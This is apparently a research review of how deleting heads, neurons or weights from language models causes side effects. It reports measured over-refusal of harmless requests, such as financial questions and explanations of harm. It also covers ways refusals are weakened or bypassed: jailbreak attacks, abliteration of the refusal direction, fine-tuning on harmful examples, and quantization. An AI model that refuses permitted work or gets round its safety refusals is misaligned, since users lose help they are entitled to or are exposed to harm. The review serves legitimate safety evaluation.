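Models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase. Induction heads appear to be one cause. They match the current place in the text to a similar earlier one and make whatever came next there more likely. If "Ms. Okafor" has appeared once, an induction head can help the model write "Okafor" after the next "Ms." The same mechanism helps a model learn a task from examples in its prompt, so removing it could reduce repetition but also make the model worse at learning from those examples.

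Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, measured this trade-off mainly in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. To find induction heads, they repeated random sequences of 50 tokens and scored each head by how strongly it attended to the matching place in an earlier copy. To find "repetition neurons", they took 1,000 texts in which the model had started to repeat itself and ranked neurons by how much their average activation rose from the 30 tokens before the repetition began to the 30 tokens after.

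They then zeroed either 250 repetition neurons at a time, from the early, middle or late layers, or the 31 heads with the highest induction scores. These removals are fairly small, at about 0.05% of the neurons or 3% of the heads.

In the main test, the prompt contained ten short sequences, labeled "Foo" if they followed a pattern, such as XHXH, and "Bar" if they didn't. The model had to label a new sequence. Doan and colleagues built five tasks of this kind and measured recall, the share of sequences in a class that the model labeled correctly. They also tested translation into English without examples and scored it with BLEU.

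| Components zeroed | Change in recall on sequences with a pattern | Change in BLEU (Czech, German, Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 neurons, middle layers | −1.5 to −7.0 points | −0.8, +0.2, 0.0 |
| 250 neurons, late layers | −38.0 to −68.0 points | −12.0, −6.7, −5.8 |
| 31 induction heads | −53.1 to −77.1 points | Not reported |

On 100 texts that originally contained repetition, zeroing late neurons reduced it by up to 40%, and zeroing the 31 heads also reduced it sharply. The heads' role was harder to isolate, because zeroing random heads also reduced repetition somewhat, and zeroing more induction heads brought some of it back. Neurons in the middle layers were the best target, because zeroing them reduced repetition with little harm to learning from examples.

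In one task, a gain on one class of sequences partly cancelled a loss on the other. The patterned sequences were symmetrical, such as XBVBX. Zeroing the induction heads lowered recall on these by 75.4 points but raised recall on sequences without a pattern by 37.9 points. Each class made up half the test items, so overall accuracy would have fallen by only about 19 points. Doan and colleagues interpret the gain as a weaker bias toward detecting patterns. A simpler explanation is that the model may have started to answer "Bar", the label for sequences without a pattern, to almost everything, which would raise recall on that class without any improvement in judgment.

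A familiar benchmark can miss the damage, depending on how the tester runs it. When the prompt contained no examples, removing the late neurons barely changed how well the model classified movie reviews as positive or negative (0.891 before and 0.894 after, on a scale from 0 to 1). With five examples, the score fell from 0.889 to 0.857 after the removal, while zeroing random late neurons raised it slightly, to 0.901. Translation got worse with or without examples, so it was a better test for the damage.

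Induction heads, which copy from earlier in the text, can produce an endless loop, but they also help a model follow examples and might help it quote a message. Doan and colleagues didn't test quotation, and nothing suggests that toxic heads are usually induction heads. Still, the company with the toxic heads could compute the induction score for each head on its deletion list before removing it.

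### Neurons that predict hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose activity predicts when a model is about to state something false. They asked six models each trivia question ten times and, for each model, kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They calculated each neuron's share of its layer's output while the model wrote the key words of the answer, then trained a classifier to predict false answers from these shares.

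The classifier adds up the neurons' contributions, each multiplied by a learned weight w. Its training includes a penalty proportional to Σ|w|, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-Neurons". They made up less than 0.1% of all neurons in every model, and there were only about nine in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The classifier detected false answers to new trivia questions with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for random neurons.

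To test what these neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 and 3, where 0 amounts to zero ablation. They measured four kinds of what they call over-compliance: accepting a false premise, adopting false information from the prompt, abandoning a right answer when the user objects, and helping with a harmful request. Compliance generally rose with the factor, though not in every model at every step.

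One of the four measures could also count a side effect as a success. In the test of false information, the prompt contains a made-up passage, and the model complies if it answers from the passage instead of from memory. A removal that makes the model rely on its memory over the prompt would improve its score on this test. But people often give a model a document because it is newer or more accurate than what the model learned in training, and the same removal could make the model ignore a revised price list, for example.

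Gao and colleagues checked one ability, answering trivia questions, while choosing the neurons. They set the strength of the penalty using the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's trivia performance with the selected neurons turned off. They report no general benchmark results after the removal, but they conclude that simply suppressing the neurons isn't enough, because suppression has to be balanced against keeping the model helpful.

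### One sample from a larger group

The selection of nine neurons may be less precise than it looks. Suppose two neurons always have identical activations and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on them. The penalty on absolute weights is the same whether all the weight goes on one neuron (|2| + |0| = 2) or is split evenly (|1| + |1| = 2), so tiny differences in the data determine which neuron makes the list. A penalty on squared weights would be 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so it would spread the weight over both neurons.

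Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested for this problem by repeating the selection with a 4-billion-weight Gemma model on three sets of questions. The classifiers again predicted false answers, but 19 of the 22 neurons they selected had a correlation stronger than 0.7, positive or negative, with at least one unselected neuron. At most a quarter of the neurons on each list also ranked at the top under a penalty on squared weights. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled data, two lists shared an average of 45% to 69% of the neurons that appeared on either.

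Deleting the listed neurons may leave much of the behavior in place if other neurons carry almost the same signal. If a different sample of questions produces a different list, deleting those neurons may also have different side effects, so an audit of one removal may not apply to the next one made by the same method.

The neurons also varied with the subject. The lists for general trivia and biomedical questions had four neurons in common, far more than chance would produce, but no neuron appeared on all three lists. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found a stronger dependence on subject across six fields, including law, finance and computer code. The probability that a classifier ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one averaged 0.783 within the field used for training and 0.563 in other fields. Guessing would give 0.5.

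Part of that gap may come from the tasks. For example, the finance task had the model label the sentiment of a sentence, and a wrong label isn't really an invented fact. Cavus and colleagues found better transfer between their three sets of factual questions, with values from 0.626 to 0.868. Vaddi and Vaddi also tested only detection and removed nothing. The two studies suggest that a list made from trivia questions would work unevenly elsewhere, but they don't show how a removal based on it would affect answers about law or finance.

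When Cavus and colleagues zeroed the neurons in two models, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2% on trivia in the Gemma model and from 48.6% to 47.7% on biomedical questions in a medical version of it. Both drops were statistically significant by McNemar's test. Doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy in both models, so the neurons did not simply control the balance between false and true answers.

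These figures are hard to interpret. When selecting the neurons, Cavus and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as wrong. If they did the same here, the accuracy scores would not distinguish refusals from hallucinations. Zeroing random neurons in the same layers also changed accuracy, by −1.4 points in one model and +1.8 in the other. The significance test compares the altered model with the original, not with this control. Cavus and colleagues did not test other abilities, and they acknowledge that general damage could explain the drop.

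### Racial bias in price advice

The cleanest of these removals is also the narrowest. Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, asked an 8-billion-weight Llama model what initial offer to make for a car, a piano or another used item, and varied only the seller's name. The prices were lower for names that Americans associate with Black people. To compare items with different prices, they used a standardized difference:

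(average for Black-associated names − average for white-associated names) / standard deviation within the groups

On the ten items with the largest gaps, the model's suggested offers to sellers with Black-associated names were lower by an average of 0.59 standard deviations.

To choose what to delete, Ma and colleagues ranked neurons by their contribution to the output, and heads by how strongly any later word attended to the name. They made separate rankings for Black-associated and white-associated names, then deleted components near the top of the first ranking but not the second. They deleted heads that were in the top 40 for Black-associated names but not in the top 5 for white-associated ones, which means at least 35 heads. For neurons, the cutoffs were the top 40% and the top 35%, so they deleted at least 5% of all neurons, which is too many to call the removal surgical.

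They chose the components in three ways. The first used the prompt they then tested. The second kept only components that appeared on the lists for all nine other items. The third did the same with nine prompts about services, hobbies and personal finance.

| Prompts used to choose components | Gap after deleting neurons | Gap after deleting heads |
|---|---|---|
| The tested prompt itself | +0.07 | −0.17 |
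| The nine other items | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Nine prompts on other topics | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Deleting neurons worked better than deleting heads in every case. The first row shows that pruning can nearly eliminate the gap, but this is a best case because Ma and colleagues tested the removal on the same prompt they had used to design it. When they chose components using other topics, deleting neurons closed less than two-fifths of the gap and deleting heads closed almost none. They conclude that the model's representation of racial bias is partly general and partly specific to each context, and that no single "bias neuron" exists.

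The second and third removals deleted fewer components than the first, because a component had to appear on nine lists to qualify for them. Some of the decline in the table may therefore reflect smaller removals rather than poorer transfer. A fair comparison would delete the same number each time. Still, the overlap between lists supports the idea that context matters. Only 12% to 16% of the neurons selected for each prompt on another topic also appeared on the list for a given item, much less than the overlap between two items.

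To check for side effects, Ma and colleagues counted how many answers were still numbers within the range of the original model's prices. At least 98% were, for every item and every removal. Odd answers rose very little, which is evidence that a removal can have few side effects on its own task. But a model could pass this check and still give poor advice, for instance by suggesting similar offers for a worn-out car and a nearly new one.

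The check also covers only prices. Heads that attend strongly to names might help a model track who said what in a long conversation, or recognize that a message mocks someone's name. Neurons that respond more to Black-associated names might help it discuss discrimination. Nobody has tested these possibilities in the pruned model. Because the removals were large, these abilities should be tested before anyone uses such a model outside a marketplace.

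### Which losses would a standard benchmark show?

Common benchmarks show some of the damage in these studies, but other losses appear only when a tester breaks down the results by task or class, or reads the output.

| Removal | Losses visible in a common benchmark score | Losses visible only in a more specific test | Important gaps in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-curvature directions | Arithmetic word problems, facts from memory | Counting objects, facts about chief executives | Refusals |
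| Weights chosen by BalancedSubnet | A moderate loss in arithmetic word problems | Alphabetical sorting, nonsense after familiar phrases | Refusals |
| Heads redundant for one benchmark | None on that benchmark | No such test | Facts, long texts, exact copying |
| Late repetition neurons | Translation | Recognizing patterns from examples | Exact copying |
| H-Neurons | One to two points of accuracy on factual questions | Possibly, using documents that contradict memory | General abilities |
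| Components tied to racial bias | No such test | None on the price prompts | Everything except price advice |

Removing redundant heads and removing components tied to bias caused no measured losses, but these two removals had the narrowest tests, so they can't be counted as evidence that careful removals are harmless in general. The widest set of tests found the most varied damage.

A tester could have predicted some of that damage, because repetition and learning from examples both depend on noticing patterns, and recited passages and rare facts both depend on information that the model seldom uses. The loss of arithmetic after an edit against recitation is less obvious, and Merullo and colleagues found it because they ran a broad set of benchmarks and reported the tasks separately. It would make sense for the company with the toxic heads to test abilities that resemble the target and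 also to break down ordinary benchmarks by task even when the overall score has barely moved.

These studies barely examined refusals. Only Gao and colleagues tested responses to harmful requests, and they counted how often the model helped with them but not how often it refused harmless requests.

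## How do removals affect refusal and other safety behavior?

Safety training teaches a chat model to refuse requests for dangerous help and to answer everything else. Removing a component can make the model refuse more requests of every kind, which leads to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. It can also make the model refuse less and help with harmful requests more often.

In this made-up example, a removal shifts the same model in one direction or the other:

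| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Shifted toward caution | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Shifted toward compliance | 80% | 100% | 90% |

A harmlessness score based only on harmful requests rises to 100% for the more cautious model, so its over-refusal looks like an improvement. The same score falls to 80% for the compliant model, which reveals the shift toward compliance. Averaging the two columns hides both shifts. A harmlessness score averaged over ordinary traffic can also miss a shift toward compliance, because few ordinary prompts call for a refusal.

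### Deleting the weights behind harmful answers

The most thorough direct evidence comes from Orgad and colleagues, who deleted at most about 0.001% of the weights in each of three models, a Llama model with 8 billion weights and two Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion. They then tested the models on 150 requests for adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1, giving high scores only to answers specific enough to be useful.

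A low score on harmful requests could mean only that the model refused. To test whether it could still produce a harmful answer, Orgad and colleagues also used eight known ways of getting past refusals. The deletion lowered harmfulness under all eight, but by different amounts. When they translated the requests into nine languages and added an instruction meant to override the model's rules, scores fell by more than 99% in all three models. Under an attack that uses very long prompts, the Llama model's score fell only from 0.425 to 0.239. In a test that largely prevented the Llama model from refusing, its score fell from about 0.67 to 0.35, and pruned models often wrote repetitive or broken text instead of a usable answer.

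The effect also spread from one kind of harm to others. Weights chosen only from malware examples also supported hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Orgad and colleagues had removed requests that belonged to both the category used for pruning and the one used for testing, so overlapping examples don't explain this. The spread was welcome here, but it means that a removal can affect behaviors beyond those in the examples an engineer picks.

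Scores on most of the 17 general benchmarks changed little. In the Llama model, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 68% to 64%, average accuracy on a group of reasoning tests fell from 63% to 58%, and perplexity rose from 6.8 to 7.1. The losses in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were about the same size. Instruction following declined most. Orgad and colleagues read the answers and found that the pruned models had become more cautious and refused too often, which suggests that some of the deleted weights normally suppress refusal.

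### Financial advice and questions about harm

Orgad and colleagues suspected that the benchmarks would miss damage to a model's answers on harmless topics close to forbidden ones. To test this, they wrote harmless questions about financial advice, a topic they chose because safety training teaches models to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading.

After pruning, the Llama model's refusal rate on these questions rose from 2.3% to 70.1%, and the share that received a long answer fell from 86.4% to 12.1%. The Qwen models still refused at most 1.4% of the questions, but the smaller one began 73% of its replies with an apology and the larger one 46%, usually before answering anyway. A test that counted only refusals would have found almost nothing wrong with the Qwen models.

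The pruned models also refused more often to discuss harm. Orgad and colleagues asked them to explain why a request was harmful without carrying it out. The original Llama model refused half of these prompts, and the pruned one refused all of them. In the smaller Qwen model, refusals rose from 1% to 99%. The pruned models kept most of their ability to explain harm, but an ordinary user could no longer access it. When the experimenters bypassed the refusals, the explanations scored 4.2 out of 5 in Llama (down from 4.6) and 3.9 in Qwen (down from 5.0).

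The company that removes toxic heads might cause a similar loss. A teacher who asks what a slur means and why it offends wants an explanation of harm, and a model that refuses to give one is no more useful than a model that can no longer answer.

A moderator might instead ask a model whether a message is harmful. After pruning, the smaller Qwen model refused to answer 91% of such questions, and Llama refused 18%. With refusals bypassed, Llama still recognized all the harmful requests, but it also called 32% of the harmless ones harmful, up from 2%. Orgad and colleagues averaged accuracy over the two kinds of request, and that average fell from 98.5% to 84%. Readers can't tell from the average alone that every added error was a false alarm.

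### When trivia scores hold and judgment of harm does not

Orgad and colleagues also deleted weights that helped the models refuse requests or explain harm, to see how these abilities depend on each other. The table compares two general measures with the models' judgments of harmful and harmless requests.

| Model | Behavior targeted | TriviaQA accuracy | Perplexity | Harmful requests called harmful | Harmless requests called harmless |
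|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | None (original) | 68% | 6.8 | 99% | 98% |
| | Harmful answers | 64% | 7.1 | 100% | 68% |
| | Refusals | 67% | 7.0 | 99% | 61% |
| | Explanations of harm | 67% | 7.1 | 17% | 26% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | None (original) | 69% | 5.2 | 99% | 100% |
| | Harmful answers | 65% | 5.6 | 90% | 88% |
| | Refusals | 69% | 5.3 | 63% | 100% |
| | Explanations of harm | 70% | 5.3 | 99% | 62% |

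Reporting only trivia and perplexity results for these models would have hidden some large regressions. The Qwen model without its refusal weights answered trivia as well as the original but failed to recognize more than a third of harmful requests. The Llama model without its explanation weights wrote coherent answers to trivia questions, but most of its replies about harm were neither yes nor no. The comparison is slightly uneven because Orgad and colleagues bypassed refusals when they tested the original models and those pruned for harmful answers, but not when they tested the other models.

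Some of the damage was harder to notice than a wrong yes-or-no answer. After an earlier and much larger deletion aimed at refusals, the Qwen model wrote explanations that were absurd but fluent, so a fluency score would not detect the problem. It wrote that a request for help with pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous, and it objected to another request because a cyberattack takes a lot of money and time.

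For any two abilities, less than 3.3% of the weights on either ability's list were on both lists. Deleting the weights on one list still damaged other abilities, so an engineer can't rule out damage to another behavior by checking that the deleted components aren't on its list.

### Why some behaviors can be separated and others can't

As a control, Orgad and colleagues deleted random weights instead, matching the original deletions in number and approximate size within each weight matrix. This changed neither harmfulness nor the benchmark scores, so the side effects came from the particular weights they had chosen. A test with random deletions would have made the original removal look safer than it was.

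They also tried to remove factual knowledge with the same method, using 1,000 trivia questions as the target. Factual accuracy fell, but the ability to produce harmful answers fell roughly in proportion in all three models. Factual knowledge evidently depends on parts of the network that many other behaviors also use. Similarly, when they tried to remove Llama's ability to detect harm, detection, trivia accuracy and coherence all declined together. A method that removes one behavior fairly cleanly can therefore do widespread damage when applied to another.

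Orgad and colleagues think that safety training makes harmful answers separable from general ability. They could reduce harmful answers by 92% in the Llama chat model, but by only 48% in the version without chat and safety training, when allowing a loss of at most five points on TriviaQA. In a series of checkpoints from OLMo 3, another open model, clear separation that didn't depend on refusal appeared only after a stage that trained the model to prefer some answers over others. Size also mattered, with harmful answers inseparable from general ability in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and best separated in those with 14 and 32 billion. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of safety training from that of other training, but they show that a clean result in one model may not carry over to another.

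If safety training creates the separation, harmless topics that resemble refused ones are the natural place to look for damage, and the financial questions support this. But not every side effect fits that pattern. Orgad and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They deleted weights in advance to prevent this, which mostly worked. However, when they used examples of reckless advice about extreme sports to choose the weights, the 14-billion-weight Qwen model got significantly worse at writing code. They suspect their settings for that run were responsible, but a tester would have had no reason to check programming after a removal based on extreme sports.

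### Further training brings much of the behavior back

The pruned models regained much of their ability to produce harmful answers after Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned them on 30 harmful examples, so deleting the weights had not erased the underlying knowledge. Some of the recovered answers looked like real instructions but had no useful content. A second model rated how much the answers would help a malicious user. The original models had a median score of 9 out of 10 after the same fine-tuning, and the pruned models generally scored lower.

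Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions, which can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, had less effect. It raised harmfulness to 0.300 in the original Llama model but to only 0.036 in the pruned one. Pruning protected the largest Qwen model less, with harmfulness reaching 0.224 without pruning and 0.153 with it.

They do not report testing whether fine-tuning also reversed the over-refusal. After fine-tuning, the model might give harmful answers again while still refusing the financial questions, or the reverse. A test of side effects therefore applies only to the model as tested, so a company that trains a pruned model further needs to test it again.

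### A larger removal and more over-refusal

Si, Li and colleagues also deleted weights to make models safer, but they removed thousands of times as many. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), they scored each weight by its size and the strength of the activations that reach it, then compared the scores on unsafe and safe answers. They pruned a tenth of the weights in one matrix, recomputed the scores, and continued until they had removed at least 3% of the model. They got the best results by searching over different pruning orders.

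The table shows the models before and after pruning. Another language model rated usefulness from 1 to 10. The harmless requests sound suspicious, which makes them a demanding test of over-refusal.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
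| Mistral-Small | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 8.0% → 0.7% | 40.2% → 43.0% | 7.40 → 6.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.7% → 1.0% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 20.2% → 3.7% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

Pruning sharply reduced unsafe answers in every model and lowered usefulness by 0.4 to 1.5 points. Mistral-7B dropped by almost a full point and its over-refusal doubled, which is hard to reconcile with Si and colleagues calling the loss of general performance negligible. Their claim that pruning offers a better balance than the alternatives is easier to defend. A prompt telling Mistral-7B to put safety first eliminated unsafe answers but made it refuse 59.7% of the harmless requests.

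Over-refusal rose in five of the six models and fell in one, a Llama model whose earlier fine-tuning had weakened its safety training. That model also lost the most usefulness. Si and colleagues don't explain the exception, so the direction of the shift has to be measured for each model.

The counts of over-refusal may be somewhat too high. In Mistral-7B, twice as many answers to the harmless requests counted as refusals after pruning, but the answers' quality rating barely changed (7.71 before and 7.73 after). In other parts of the study, Si and colleagues recognized refusals with a list of phrases that includes the single word "illegal". If they also used this list here, some helpful answers that contained a legal warning would count as refusals. Reading a sample of the answers would show whether this happened.

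The same study shows that a usefulness score can miss severe over-refusal. A version of Mistral-7B that another team had fine-tuned for safety, without pruning, refused all the suspicious-sounding harmless requests. It still scored 8.16 for usefulness, slightly higher than the original model's 8.07, because the usefulness test consisted of ordinary questions that gave the model no reason to refuse.

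### Heads that hold back a refusal

Both of these studies deleted individual weights, whereas Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) deleted attention heads in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, which makes their experiment the closest to what the company did. They studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Several of these models seemed to recognize a harmful request while thinking but answered it anyway.

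Yin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's activations whether it would refuse. The predicted chance of refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer. They then fed each attention head's output into the classifier separately to see whether the head pushed toward or away from refusal, and found that a small number pushed strongly away.

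Ablating 3% of the heads brought the share of successful attacks below 10%. Without ablation, 19% to 38% of attacks succeeded in two of the models, depending on the model and the test. In a model with 1,024 heads, 3% is about 31 heads, which is about the size of the company's removal.

The side effects of this removal are unknown because Yin and colleagues give no reasoning or over-refusal scores for the models with ablated heads. They report that MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 42.7% to 41.7% in one model and from 45.4% to 44.7% in another, but they had fine-tuned those models on 700 selected examples, so the figures don't show the effect of ablating heads.

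There is reason to expect that removing heads will harm other behavior. Yin and colleagues avoided removing 10% of the heads when generating text because the output might collapse, and they rescaled the remaining activations to keep it stable. They also warn that an intervention could harm other tasks that use the same activations, and they recommend fine-tuning as more practical. A head that suppresses refusal may help the model answer requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and deleting it could make the model refuse them. The obvious test would use harmless requests that sound suspicious, like those in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, along with mathematics problems that require long reasoning.

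*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that removing a refusal direction from reasoning models typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30% of the original values.

### Stock picks after the removal of refusal

Most tests of safety edits use prompts about safety, but *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested for side effects on a task unrelated to refusal. "Abliteration" is the common name for removing a model's refusal direction from its weights, and people who publish such models often present the edit as removing only refusals.

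Fafuła compared the official versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model with edited versions from a single publisher. Each version played a fund's research director and predicted whether a stock would rise or fall. The test covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, with five answers for each company and week, for a total of 5,400 decisions per version and 21,600 overall. Both versions of a model received identical reports and instructions. Next week's stock price is nearly unpredictable, so a consistent difference between the two versions would reflect an inclination rather than skill.

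The original models never refused the task in 10,800 decisions, so the edit had no refusals to remove. It still changed the answers:

| | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that a stock would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| 95% confidence interval | +8.5 to +16.0 | +5.0 to +9.7 |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |

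A rising market can't explain the extra optimism, because both versions of each model were tested on the same market, and the difference also appeared in weeks when the market fell. The edited models still followed instructions. All their answers were in the required format, although the edited Gemma model less often named a specific event or price that would change its answer (85% of answers, down from 95%).

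Stated confidence rose in Qwen and fell very slightly in Gemma. If the edit had only made the models less inhibited, both would probably have become more confident. An auditor who found the rise in Qwen could not have assumed that Gemma's confidence also rose.

### What was decided in advance

Fafuła preregistered three predictions, which makes it harder to pick out whichever differences happened to look interesting. Only one of them held up as a preregistered result:

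- The edited models would be more optimistic. The data confirmed this in both families.
- The original models would more often state a confidence of 0.45 or lower. Almost no answer from any model was that low, so the test was uninformative. At a cutoff of 0.60, chosen after seeing the data, the Gemma result went the other way.
- The original models would express more doubt when asked to criticize their own decision. Fafuła had promised to fix the list of doubt words before collecting data but did so afterward, and therefore treats this result as exploratory.

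The result for average confidence is exploratory too, so the evidence for greater optimism is stronger than the evidence for opposite shifts in confidence.

Fafuła also discarded two sets of results. One came from a pilot in which different software had quantized the original and edited models. The pilot seemed to show that the edit removed doubt, but when both models ran at full precision, the edited Gemma model stated slightly lower confidence than the original. The other came from the first full run, where the edited Gemma model had an outdated prompt template that garbled the instructions. Fafuła repeated all 5,400 decisions with the correct template. The plan had been to add the 40 medium-sized companies only if the first 20 companies showed an effect, and the decision to add them had relied partly on the bad run. The repeated run showed an even clearer effect, so the decision would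 have been the same.

Fafuła did not remove a random direction from the same models for comparison, so the study can't show how much of the change comes from removing refusal in particular and how much would follow from any edit of this size. The publisher's exact procedure isn't fully public. The task used only one role and one language, Polish. The added optimism might also be part of a general tendency to agree or to sound positive.

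### Why this is only indirect evidence about heads

A little algebra shows how removing a refusal direction could change a stock prediction. Let v be the refusal direction and u a direction that represents optimism. Removing v changes the amount of optimism in the residual stream h from h · u to

h · u − (h · v)(v · u)

The second term is zero only if h has no component along v or if v and u are perpendicular. A harmless prompt can have a large negative value along v, because the model represents it as clearly safe to answer. If h · v is −3 and v · u is 0.2, the edit raises optimism by 0.6, whereas in another model where v · u is −0.2, the same edit lowers it by 0.6. Such differences could explain why confidence moved in opposite directions. Fafuła proposes measuring them but has not yet done so.

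Deleting a head removes its entire output, not just the part along v, so it might not change optimism but might damage a behavior that removing a direction would not have affected. Fafuła's study is a good reason to test behaviors that seem unrelated to the target, but we can't use its 12-point shift to estimate how large a side effect deleting a few dozen heads would have.

### Ordinary compression can weaken refusal

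Removals meant to improve safety mostly shifted models toward caution. Compression often shifts them toward compliance.

*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) adds a safeguard to a method that decides which parts of a model to skip for each batch of prompts. When a prompt produces activations like those of known harmful prompts, the method keeps the parts that are most active on harmful prompts, since these probably include the ones needed for refusal.

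The experiment compared both versions on Llama-2-7B-Chat at a pruning ratio of 30%. Scores are F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are correct, scaled so that the unpruned model scores 1. The ordinary method scored 0.585 and the protected one 0.760. The paper's table gives 0.645 for the ordinary method, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but the protected version is ahead either way. The protected version refused 57% of the test prompts, compared with 38% for the ordinary method and 32% for random pruning.

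Explicitly protecting refusal helped, which supports including refusal examples in a preservation set. But even the protected model scored well below 1, so protection did not restore the original behavior.

Some compressed models refuse fewer harmful requests even though their general scores hold steady. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 45 quantized versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine of them, a standard measure of text quality fell by less than 2 points or improved, while refusals of harmful requests dropped by 12 to 68 points. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion weights gained 8.5 points in quality and lost 68 points in refusals. The milder formats, which keep five or more bits per weight, changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points. Kadadekar concludes that good quality scores don't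 justify skipping direct safety tests.

Averaging safety scores can also make such a loss look small. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, deleted between an eighth and a quarter of the layers in four small chat models. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before the deletion and 29% to 51% after it. The main safety score was the average of this refusal rate and the share of harmless prompts that the model answered. For one Llama model, the score fell from 0.83 to about 0.62, which is 75% of its original value. But a model that answers everything, or refuses everything, scores 0.5, and the Llama model kept only 39% of its original margin above 0.5. Dhoka and colleagues therefore advise reading the two rates together.

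### When a missing refusal is just broken text

A drop in refusals doesn't always mean that a model has become more willing to help with harm, because a badly damaged model may produce neither a refusal nor a usable answer. In tests by Patel and colleagues, average toxicity fell again at the heaviest levels of pruning, which they suggest happened because the text had become flatter and less coherent. In the case of the toxic heads, the company relied on a toxicity classifier, which could give a model a better score for this kind of damage.

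*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorts responses to harmful prompts into coherent refusals, incoherent text and coherent harmful answers. In a model that reads both images and text, these responses changed sharply when pruning removed somewhere between 30% and 50% of the weights. After quantization to 4 bits, 33.9% of responses were coherent refusals and only 1.9% were incoherent.

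The same experiment tested whether a few components were essential to refusal. In the model with half its weights pruned, the coherent refusal rate was 32.5% after deleting 30 components that had looked critical to safety, compared with 32.6% after deleting random components. Refusal in this model may depend on many components, or other components may have taken over when those 30 were deleted.

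## Do the remaining components compensate for what was removed?

When deleting a component that looked important changes almost nothing, the component may have mattered less than it seemed, or the rest of the model may have made up for the loss. In the vision-language experiment, deleting 30 components that looked critical to refusal had no more effect than deleting random ones, and either explanation could account for that result.

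If the removed component did nothing, the edited model works as it did before. If other components compensated for the removal, the score is the same, but the model now depends on fewer parts and may fail on inputs where the compensation doesn't work. In this compensation, called self-repair, later components compute a different output because they receive a different input. It involves no training and no change to the remaining weights.

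### Backup heads in GPT-2

Self-repair came to light in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which tested GPT-2 small on one kind of unfinished sentence about two people. In one example, Mary and John visit a store, John hands a drink to someone, and the model has to name the recipient, "Mary". The model's score was its margin, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The average margin was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

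Wang and colleagues traced this ability to 26 heads. Three of them, the name movers, attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and raise its logit. When the researchers ablated all three at once, they were surprised that the margin fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, were now supplying the name. Four of the eight had closely resembled name movers before the ablation. The others had behaved differently, for example by attending equally to both names.

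Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one part.

They also tested whether their list of heads was complete. If the 26 heads explained the whole ability, deleting some of them should have the same effect in the full model as in a model where only those 26 work normally. This was roughly true for random subsets and for whole groups, such as the name movers. But a deliberate search for bad cases found subsets where the two models' margins differed by up to 3.09, 87% of the original margin. Even in a small model on a very simple task, heads that a careful study had left out could matter a great deal once others were removed.

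### The Hydra effect and ordinary text

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behavior in a model with 7 billion weights trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on a different prompt. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the answer.

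A second response came from some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer. They lowered it less after an attention layer that promoted this answer was removed. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

McGrath and colleagues used a toy example to show how different mechanisms can look alike. Suppose one component adds x to a logit and a later component also contributes to that logit. If the later component always subtracts whatever the first one adds, the total is zero whether or not the first is present. If the later component normally adds nothing but adds x when the first is missing, the total is always x. In both cases, deleting the first component has no effect on the output.

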